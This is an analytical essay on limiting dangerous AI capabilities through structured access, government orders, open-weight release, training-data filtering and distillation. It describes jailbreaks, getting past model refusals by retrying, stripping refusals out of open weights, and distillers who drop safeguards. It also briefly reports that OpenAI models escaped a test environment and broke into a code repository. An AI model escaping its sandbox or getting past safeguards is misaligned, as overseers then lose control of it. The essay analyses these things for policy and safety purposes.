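Growth of this kind raises the risk, as the formula from the previous section shows. Suppose that each organisation has a one in a thousand chance each year of employing somebody who misuses the model undetected. The chance of at least one such case in a year is 5% with 50 organisations, 18% with 200 and 86% with 2,000. Nobody knows the true rate, and a misuser inside a partner organisation does much less damage than a leak of the weights, because Anthropic can cut that person off. But organisations are on the list because they can do something useful with the model, so a developer will always have good reasons to add more.

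### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 June, Anthropic stopped relying on a single access list and released two products built on one model. In its launch post, Anthropic described Claude Fable 5 as a Mythos-class model made safe for general use. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards lifted, and at first only Glasswing partners could use it.

Fable's classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). When they flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answered it, and the service notified the user. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. It also began storing all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests.

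Anthropic also divided the permissions by subject. Glasswing partners got the model without its cybersecurity safeguards. Selected biologists were to get it without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones in place, so that a biologist who proved untrustworthy would not also have a tool for breaking into computers.

The biology restriction diverted most requests about biology and chemistry, whereas Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. One reason for the change was a test on viruses that doctors use to deliver gene therapy, the same field in which Nielsen had predicted that companies would want unrestricted models. Models had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. The correct answers came from unpublished work by the company Dyno Therapeutics, so a model could not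 have remembered them. Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task.

This is a modest example of a model working out biological facts that nobody had told it. Shell assembly was the simplest viral trait to predict, and predicting it is a long way from designing a dangerous virus. But it shows why a list of forbidden topics is a poor defence against a model working out dangerous knowledge again. If a model can reach a dangerous result through ordinary biology, a developer has to block a lot of ordinary biology to be sure of stopping it.

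Customers complained, and Anthropic has since narrowed the safeguards. Anthropic explained in *Made with Fable 5.1* that, from September, anyone could use Fable to find vulnerabilities but not to develop exploits, which are working methods of using those vulnerabilities in an attack. It expected users of its programming tool to see about 60% fewer interventions from the cybersecurity safeguards. With Fable 5.2, released in November, cybersecurity blocks fell by about another 60% and biology blocks by about 40%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If the two cybersecurity figures measure the same thing, more than four-fifths of those blocks have gone since June. Anthropic says the protection is as robust as before. That may be right, since many of the old blocks stopped harmless work, but the number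 of blocks doesn't show whether dangerous requests are still being blocked.

Fable and Mythos are still one model, and organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2 through two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026)). Businesses outside the cybersecurity programme can also use Mythos 5.2 indirectly, through a product that scans their code for flaws and tracks the repairs. Shevlane described a similar arrangement for GPT-3, in which OpenAI was wary of open-ended chatbots but would probably have accepted one that answered only mathematics questions. A narrow product lets people benefit from a dangerous model without letting them ask it whatever they like.

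The 30-day record requirement has become less strict. Anthropic is testing a system that automatically monitors records in the customer's own storage, so that businesses can keep their data to themselves. Help Net Security reported that Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe were among the first to try it, and that eligible customers could keep using the models with no data retained until they adopted it. Until then, there will be less to examine if one of those customers misuses the model.

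Ordinary models also keep catching up with earlier restricted ones. On a test of rediscovering known software flaws, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 78.3% for Mythos 5.1, 89.6% for Mythos 5.2 and 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards switched off. Opus 5.5 is not a Mythos model, yet it scored slightly higher than September's Mythos 5.1. Anthropic therefore has to put safeguards on each new model that reaches the same level, including the cheaper ones.

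### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI reached a similar arrangement two months later. In August it delayed a model, GPT-6 Astra, after testing its hacking abilities. Days later it split Daybreak, its access programme for people who defend computer systems, into two tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* recommends the Blue tier for most defenders. This tier provides general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work. Axios's *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes it more bluntly, as a model without its system-level cyber guardrails. The Red tier provides models trained specifically for security research, including work on exploits.

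On 1 September OpenAI classed Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level, and said only a small group of testers would get its full cyber abilities (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*). Two days later it began a wider release of a version that refuses advanced cybersecurity requests.

The strongest functions are now in a separate model. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, to selected Red customers and planned to give all approved Red customers access within weeks (The Indian Express, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*). Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, attributed the slow rollout to fears that the model could greatly strengthen attacks in the wrong hands. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cybersecurity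 tasks, even when Astra does not refuse (The Vanguard USA, *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, 2026).

Approved customers must verify their identities, and Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that OpenAI accepts connections to high-risk tools only from internet addresses it has approved. But the number of users is growing. Thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak, and OpenAI lets partner companies build its cyber models into products for their own clients (TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*). OpenAI therefore relies partly on how well its partners know those clients.

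Vetting customers doesn't stop a model from going further than its customer asked. During the summer, OpenAI's 5.6 models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of a major online code repository. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber on a simulation of that incident. In one test, the new model stayed within its permitted scope 99.93% of the time, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. Even at the new model's rate, a service that runs a very large number of tasks would still have some failures.

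### The order of 12 June

On 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic received a letter from the United States government ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The order relied on Anthropic still holding the weights. A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)). Its legal basis was export control law, which restricts the technology foreigners may obtain.

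Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, Americans included, although the order did not require a general shutdown, as CADE pointed out in *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026). In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said only that it had to do so "to ensure compliance". VPNCentral reported in *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive* that the company could not reliably apply a nationality rule in real time. Anthropic's statement does not give this reason, but it is plausible. A service can ask for an email address and a credit card without learning anyone's citizenship, and an American company may have foreign staff who share its account. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called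 the order an escalation in export controls and told AI companies to consider whether they needed ways to check users' nationality.

Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, and that this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It said other public models could find them without a jailbreak, and that the level of ability in the report it had seen was "widely available from other models (including OpenAI's GPT-5.5)".

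In that remark, Anthropic was comparing other models with what the jailbreak had produced, not with everything Fable could do. Three days earlier, it had said that Mythos 5, the same model as Fable, had the strongest cybersecurity abilities in the world. Both claims can be true if the jailbreak reached only a small part of what the model could do.

The government may have feared that a better jailbreak would unlock the rest. Anthropic itself thought somebody would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of abilities. Outside testers had not found one in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short initial trial. Anthropic argued that no developer could prevent every jailbreak, so if the government held everyone to the standard of recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak, almost all new releases would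 stop. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but wanted the process to be set out in statute and based on technical facts.

The suspension lasted until 30 June, when the government lifted the export controls. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations with the government's approval, and Fable 5 returned to general use. The episode also affected access to the next version, Mythos 5.1, which in September was still available only to a set of US organisations. Anthropic was working with the government on admitting others, including some abroad. In November it described the users of Mythos 5.2 simply as vetted organisations.

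### What an order to one company can contain

The order worked quickly. Anthropic withdrew a model from hundreds of millions of people, by its own count. No government could have done that if those people had downloaded the weights. For 18 days, nobody outside the company could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 through its service to work out anything dangerous.

The order did not affect answers that customers had obtained in the three days before it. It also did not affect Anthropic's other models, which would have included Mythos Preview. Anthropic's Glasswing partners had been using that model since April, and Anthropic considered it about as strong as Mythos 5, or slightly weaker, in most cases. The order did not apply to other developers' models either. If the government was worried about the ability that the jailbreak had actually revealed, and Anthropic was right that GPT-5.5 had it too, the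 order left that ability available in GPT-5.5.

Suppose instead that the worry was about something only the Mythos models could do. Anthropic would then have held every model above the relevant threshold, and a single order covering them all would have kept the capability from all outside users. Controlling a single company works best in this case, but only until a second developer reaches the same level.

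Restricting access by nationality is harder to defend as containment. Shevlane's use controls concern who is using a model and why, and citizenship is only one fact about who the user is. As written, the order would have let an American criminal keep using Fable while shutting out a foreign engineer working on its safeguards. Nationality makes more sense as a criterion if the government wanted to keep the models from other states. Even then, the order would only have delayed a state that could build a similar model of its own.

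### People and developers outside the controls

Screening can fail because a patient user may find wording that the classifiers do not recognise as dangerous. The other limits would remain even if screening were perfect.

A developer's own staff can use the model before any customer does. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser and to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the kernel of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet. Of the Linux flaws, 588 were previously unknown. The Linux work cost $1.2 million, according to TechCrunch, or less than $1,300 per flaw. Until the researchers reported the flaws so that others could fix them, a few employees of one company had the means to break into an enormous number of computers. A developer can log and limit what each employee does, but nobody can hold the company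 itself to account unless an outsider can inspect it.

Governments can also have unrestricted access to a model that is restricted for the public. American and British officials tested Fable's safeguards before its release, and the US government has helped decide who may use Mythos. Shevlane suggested that developers could use structured access to refuse service to repressive governments. But the June order showed that a government with authority over a developer can decide whom the developer refuses, and the developer would find it hard to refuse that government if it wanted the model for itself.

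Shevlane expected people to object that structured access concentrates power in developers' hands. He replied that publishing a model lets everyone use it but gives them no say over how others do, and that only laws or shared institutions could give them that. He also doubted that wide availability would help the weak, offering the crude analogy of handcuffs, which anyone might buy but which mostly help the police, who have the legal right to use them. His reply is a fair answer to the claim that open release would share power equally, but it doesn't make developers more accountable. For that, he looked to government standards or independent bodies.

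He also proposed a central service that would host models from many developers and apply common rules to them. It would help small laboratories that cannot afford their own controls, but developers who didn't want controls could decline to join. Currently, Anthropic and OpenAI each decide whom to trust, so someone turned down by one can apply to the other. Some security researchers have told TechCrunch that even the limits on approved defenders in Daybreak's Blue tier put them at a disadvantage, because attackers can use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

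## Models whose weights are published

If Anthropic and OpenAI both turn someone away, that person can download a model instead. Several companies, including the Chinese firms Z.ai and DeepSeek, publish the weights of capable models, and these models are only months behind the best closed ones.

### What the developer gives up

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* stresses that a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the controls that structured access provides, including the ability to fix a safeguard when someone finds a flaw in it.

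*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between closed and open-weight models with two examples from OpenAI. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

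A developer can still take the weights down, which slows their spread, or publish a safer replacement and hope that users switch. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* suggests both, but neither affects someone who already has the dangerous version and wants to keep it. Licence terms are also hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, yet people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes.

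AISI distinguishes safeguards that a developer puts around a model, such as filters, from those it trains into the weights, such as refusals. A developer can publish its filters too, and they help honest users avoid accidents, but anyone running the weights can leave them out. Refusals are part of the weights, but further training can remove them. According to AISI, this can take only minutes, even when the developer has used techniques designed to prevent it. Casper and colleagues report that people have already altered thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, so someone who wants such a model doesn't need to know how to make one.

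### Testing GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro

In 2026 two government institutes tested leading Chinese open-weight models without removing their refusals. AISI gave hacking tasks to Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro and found that their safeguards hardly hindered the work. V4-Pro occasionally refused, mainly on reverse-engineering tasks, and AISI got past these refusals by retrying a few times.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of a set of 30 hacking requests that each stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. It still refused fairly reliably when CAISI added publicly known jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten tasks that required it to develop a working exploit without stating such a purpose. It answered sensitive biology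 questions less often than the other Chinese models in the comparison but much more often than the American ones. CAISI graded how fully the model answered these questions, not whether the answers were correct.

In tests by SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The wording of the tasks may explain much of the difference from CAISI's findings. A model that mostly refuses people who state bad intentions will stop very few malicious users, because they can hide their intentions.

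CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model, because it tried only different prompts, and anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals altogether. A developer that wants to publish a safe model therefore has to make one that lacks the dangerous ability.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the weights

Researchers first tried to remove knowledge from models that had already learned it. They used fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, step by step, on a smaller set of examples. But fine-tuning can also restore what it has removed. Casper and colleagues observe that researchers who propose such defences often report that they withstand thousands of steps or examples of hostile fine-tuning, but that in outside tests the best last only several hundred steps. *TamperBench* (2026) repeats that observation, offers a common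 test, and reports results for 21 open-weight models under nine kinds of tampering.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) suggest that training of this kind has trouble reaching deeply enough into what a model knows. They tried instead to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. They had a language model list key terms from about 24,000 documents on biology that could be relevant to weapons, such as work on enhancing viruses. Their stricter filter removed every training document that contained at least two of those terms, 8 to 9% of the total. A gentler version used a classifier in the last stage of training to keep harmless documents that the stricter filter would have removed. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation required.

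Researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). To measure the effect of filtering the training data, they asked the models about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The filtered models did much worse on these questions than an unfiltered model, but no worse on tests of unrelated knowledge and common sense.

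O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the filtered-out knowledge back into the models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the relevant scientific text. The filtering withstood this, lasting more than ten times as long as the best defences added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text didn't bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly undid one of the other defences.

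That is an impressive gain over earlier methods, but it is still a low barrier. The 10,000 training steps took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone able to run a hundred steps could easily run thousands more. They think the harder part may be getting good training material. Their own set of documents and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous set would require rarer expertise. Casper and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, say it is unclear whether this is a real obstacle. Even if it is, only one person has to overcome it, because that person can publish the altered model.

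The filtered models did badly when they had to answer from memory, but they could use the missing information when someone supplied it. They answered well in a test where each of 1,000 questions came with the abstract of a scientific paper that contained the answer. O'Brien and colleagues could stop the models from using supplied information by adding a second defence, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen topics. But no model they tested held up when it was both fine-tuned and given the information.

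### Training a model against a subject

The newest results are in *DETER*, where Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested whether a developer could go further than filtering by actively making the model worse at a subject while it learns everything else. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text and trained the model on the rest, but every 50 steps they added one step that made it worse at predicting some of the removed documents.

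They then measured how much medical text an attacker would have to fine-tune the model on for it to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives the amounts in millions of tokens.

| Weights in the model | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.39 | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.47 | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 1.58 | 14 |
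| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 2.09 | 20 |

Glarou and Jaggi also tested one defence added after training, which took only 1.3 to 1.5 times as much text to undo as filtering alone, whatever the size of the model. The advantage of suppression grew with size, which is encouraging, but the largest figure, 2.09 million tokens, is only about 0.01% of that model's training text. The attacks undid every defence tested. On medical questions, a finer filter that removed medical words as well as documents gave about as much protection by the end of the longest attacks. Glarou and Jaggi say their results do not establish that the trend with size would continue in larger models or for hazardous knowledge.

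Filtering appears far weaker in this study than in *Deep Ignorance*, where it withstood 300 million tokens of hostile training, but the two studies measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues counted correct answers to questions about specialised facts, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the next word of a medical paper. That depends partly on style and vocabulary, which a model may pick up long before it learns the facts. The models also differed in size, and neither study shows how much hostile training a filtered model as large as today's leading ones would withstand.

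### Whether a model can reason its way back

These experiments tested whether a model could recall facts or predict text about a subject, not whether a strong reasoner could work out a fact it had never read. The models in *Deep Ignorance* had no training in following instructions, and O'Brien and colleagues stopped once the unfiltered model could answer about half of a set of multiple-choice questions. Such a model was unlikely to work out anything difficult, with or without a filter, and the EPFL models were smaller still.

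The Nth Country physicists worked under a similar filter, and the physics still available to them was enough for a serious design. The stricter filter in *Deep Ignorance* is broader and removes a good deal of ordinary biology, so it may take away the premises a model would need to reach a dangerous conclusion as well as the conclusion itself. Filtering more broadly can make derivation harder, but it also makes the model less useful to honest biologists.

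But anyone who runs an open-weight model can supply the missing premises, because they are in published papers. Even the small filtered models could use a paper when it was included in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if information is easy to find, people can search for it themselves, and the model adds little. This is a good answer for facts that someone has already written down, but it is much weaker for rederivation, because the papers then contain only the starting points and the model supplies the reasoning the user lacks.

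Casper and colleagues suggest that a model that knows nothing of a field may also be worse at finding and using the right papers, since human experts search their own field better than outsiders do. They know of no direct test of this in large models.

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to the question, which tests whether a model can infer a censored fact from hints scattered through its training data. In one task, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on thousands of statements giving the distance or direction from an unnamed place to known cities. No single statement identified the place. Afterwards the model could often say which country "City 50337" was in and what people ate there, because it had worked out that the city was Paris. It did this without writing out any reasoning, so nobody could have followed the inference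 by reading its output.

On other tasks, the model could often state a mathematical rule after seeing only examples of it, but it failed to learn some rules and was unreliable at inferring complex structures. GPT-4 did better than the older GPT-3.5 on every task on which Treutlein and colleagues compared them. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) found similar evidence of inference in a small later study, *Out-of-Context Abduction*. They trained GPT-4o on descriptions of invented chatbots but on none of their conversations. When then shown typical replies, the model correctly named at least one of the chatbots.

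In these two examples the model had to recognise something it had already read about: it knew where Paris was, and it had read the chatbot's description. Rederiving a dangerous result would be harder, because the model would have to reach a conclusion that appears nowhere in what it has read. However, Treutlein and colleagues did not let their models reason step by step, as current models do before they answer. The experiments show that deleting every statement of a fact may not keep a model from learning it, but they don't show how far a strong model could get beyond what it has read.

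There is a little evidence from a stronger model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI roughly halved the biology-related data when it trained gpt-oss. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability that had the full amount. This shows that a developer can cut a lot of data and lose very little of the ability it wanted to limit. But halving the data is much milder than removing it, since a model may need to read a fact only a few times to learn it, so the result does not show that gpt-oss worked out anything missing from its training data.

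Casper and colleagues list it as an open problem whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that has passed a filter. A direct test would remove a harmless field's main results from the training data of a strong reasoning model, leave the groundwork in place and ask the model to work out the results. This would be expensive because it means training a leading model from scratch. Until someone runs such a test, filtering is best regarded as a defence against models that can't produce the answer unless it was in their training data. Models that reason better should depend less on having been trained on the answer, so filtering is likely to work least well on the strongest reasoners, which are the models that worry people most.

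### Testing the worst case before release

A developer can also measure what a model could do once attackers have removed every safeguard. OpenAI did this before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues trained a version that no longer refused, then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but who could not train such a model from scratch.

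Wallace and colleagues compared the altered gpt-oss with three open-weight models and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of risk. A model at the High level in biology could give novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss was weaker than o3 overall. It was slightly ahead of the other open-weight models in biology, but the researchers did not think the lead was large enough for its release to substantially advance what such models could do. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach the High level in either field.

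Testing a model after hostile fine-tuning is a much better basis for a release decision than checking how often it refuses. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release. Comparing the model with existing open-weight models also makes sense, because a second unrestricted model adds little risk if it can do only what the first could. But if every developer compares its model only with the last one published, small increases in capability can add up to cross the rederivation threshold without any single release seeming important. A fixed limit such as OpenAI's High level guards against this if the developer respects it.

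The testers also had to predict what people would do with the model later. Training methods and the software around models continue to improve after the weights are published, and Casper and colleagues note that fairly simple changes have raised some models well above their advertised abilities. A model that is safely below a limit when released may be above it two years later, and its developer can't undo the release.

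### The case for publishing weights

Open weights have benefits that are hard to provide through structured access. Researchers can examine the inside of a model and test it in ways that its developer might not allow. When DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model, independent safety researchers could study one close to the best of its time, and some of AISI's research requires access to weights. A business or hospital can also run an open model on its own machines, without sending confidential records to an outside company.

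An open-weight model is also dependable, because nobody can change or withdraw it. The American order of June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 for customers everywhere for 18 days. No order to Z.ai could take GLM-5.2 away from someone who has already downloaded it. This gives people outside the United States and China a strong reason to prefer weights they hold themselves, and it gives a few companies or governments less power to decide who may use AI.

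AISI estimated that one long simulated attack on a computer network would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far. Low prices help poorer users and people defending small organisations, as well as attackers.

Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that there is little direct evidence of what advanced open-weight models add to the economy. They infer a benefit from studies of open-source software and from the growth of open projects. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, counted nearly 150,000 open projects using generative AI in 2024, about twice as many as a year earlier.

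Many of these benefits come from models that are far from able to work out a dangerous result. Among the ten most downloaded open-weight text models in Özcan and colleagues' survey, some were about 400 times larger than others. A rule that applied only above the rederivation threshold would not affect the small ones. It would mainly burden people who need the strongest models, including researchers who want to check a developer's claims about safety and organisations that can't send their data to someone else. Developers could meet some of the researchers' needs by giving them access to the weights on secure computers, but the developers would then decide who could check their claims.

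### Releasing a model in stages

Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of release instead of a simple choice between open and closed models. A model would be opened further only when there is credible evidence that the developer can control the risks. AISI suggests that developers widen access gradually, learn who their users are, and watch what happens at each stage before publishing the weights. It considers audits with full access to the model especially important, because auditors can then alter the model as an attacker would.

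Some arrangements fall between a closed service and full publication. A developer can give users part of a model and keep the rest on its own servers, but this slows the model down, and users may be able to reconstruct the missing part. A developer can also tie a model to particular secure chips, but many users don't have them. Finally, a developer could publish the weights in encrypted form and control which inputs the model will accept. Casper and colleagues report that current encryption methods can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, whereas even the modest models in *Deep Ignorance* had 6.9 billion.

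Gradual release is most useful for discovering, while the developer can still withdraw a model, that it should not be published. The stages protect people only if the developer is prepared to stop, which may mean disappointing customers and falling behind competitors. A developer's caution also covers only its own model. Özcan and colleagues point out that when one company considers a model too dangerous to publish, another can release a comparable one with hardly any evaluation.

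## Copying a restricted model by distillation or theft

A company that wants to match a restricted model can train its own model on the restricted model's answers or steal the weights, instead of developing all the same abilities independently. Either method can produce a model that nobody controls, even if the owner keeps control of the original.

### What the student learns from the teacher

Training one model on the outputs of another is known as distillation. The stronger model is the teacher and the weaker one is the student. The distiller sends the teacher a large number of questions and keeps the answers. The student then tries to predict each answer word by word, and a procedure adjusts its weights so that the teacher's words become more likely. If x is the question and y₁, y₂, … are the words of the teacher's answer, training reduces

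L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the student gives to each word after seeing the question and the words before it. The teacher's weights don't appear in the formula. A distiller needs only the answers, which any customer can buy.

An answer alone shows little about how the teacher reached it. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic regards transcripts of this reasoning as the most valuable data for distillers, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. A student trained on these transcripts can learn the intermediate steps as well as the results. The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts, and further training then rewards the better ones. This lets the student learn from answers the teacher has never written, so the teacher's ability is not a strict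 upper limit on the student's.

Most distillation is legitimate, and developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. It requires a student model that is already fairly capable, and the chips and staff to train it. Distillation therefore lets more companies build models that can rederive restricted knowledge, but it doesn't let an individual with a laptop build one.

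### Why a copy need not refuse

The filters and records around a restricted model stay on the developer's computers. The student model can learn the refusals trained into the original's weights only from examples of refusing, which the distiller can leave out. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that illicit copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. A distiller may add its own safeguards, but they offer little protection if it publishes the weights.

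The teacher's filters keep some knowledge from the student. When somebody asked Claude Fable 5 about a sensitive area of biology, for example, an older model answered instead, so a distiller would have collected few of Fable's answers on the subject. But it could still have collected Fable's reasoning about mathematics and programming. If the student learned to reason better from these, it could apply that skill to biology it had read in public papers. A filter that blocks dangerous subjects can't prevent this, though how well reasoning carries over from one field to another is uncertain.

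### The accusations of 2026

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to a US House of Representatives committee accusing the Chinese company DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models (Taipei Times, 2026). FDD, a Washington institute that favours tougher policy on China, adds in *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) that OpenAI described the use of unauthorised resellers and possible attempts to override ChatGPT's safeguards on chemical and biological weapons. Mahmood (2026) testified to the same committee, in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, that OpenAI had also reported distillation attempts from Russia.

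Anthropic gave more detail on 23 February, alleging that three Chinese companies had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, and said DeepSeek had also used Claude to grade answers. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used resellers. Anthropic said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

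The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could reach. Anthropic said it recognised the campaigns by comparing accounts and finding shared payment methods, synchronised timing and thousands of near-identical requests.

In September, Anthropic reported much larger numbers. The table shows those listed in EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), with daily averages calculated from them. Zhipu is another name for Z.ai.

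| Company | Alleged exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026) reports that in a memo of 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the White House's top science adviser, accused foreign organisations, most of them in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to ASIS International, he also wrote that distillers could deliberately strip out security protocols.

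On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models, in the joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They said the Chinese government probably knew about it. They also alleged that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Anthropic had launched Fable only three months earlier, with classifiers meant to catch distillation, and had switched it off for 18 days of that time. If the agencies are right, a restricted model can contribute to an unrestricted one within months of its launch.

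China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound". A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai presents them as part of a new round of technology controls, driven by American unease about China's progress, especially its open-source models. The practice is not limited to Chinese companies. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that, according to OpenAI, Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had trained models on OpenAI's outputs.

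Several accusers have independently described similar campaigns, so large-scale distillation probably took place. But Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders can't check the account data behind the claims. The agencies' advisory also lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, although OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they don't say so.

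### How much the copies gained

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy. The campaigns are good evidence that the companies valued the data, but not that their models would have been much worse without it. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which supports strong action against distillers, concedes that the public record doesn't yet show how central distillation is to any particular laboratory.

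Mahmood argues that distillation may explain why the best Chinese models have stayed a fairly steady few months behind the best American ones, because independent research would be unlikely to produce such a regular gap. This is weak evidence at most, since companies that read the same published research and buy slightly worse chips could also trail by a steady margin. Mahmood also acknowledges that it is hard to estimate how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI.

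A more independent assessment, the Interconnects newsletter article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, calls the benefits "very jagged". A company that lacks a full training process for some ability can gain a great deal by quickly distilling data from the leader in that field. But according to the article, most distillation is fairly benign and involves using another company's model to clean up and refine existing data. Uneven gains could still undermine containment, because a model that is mediocre overall may be strong in the one field that matters.

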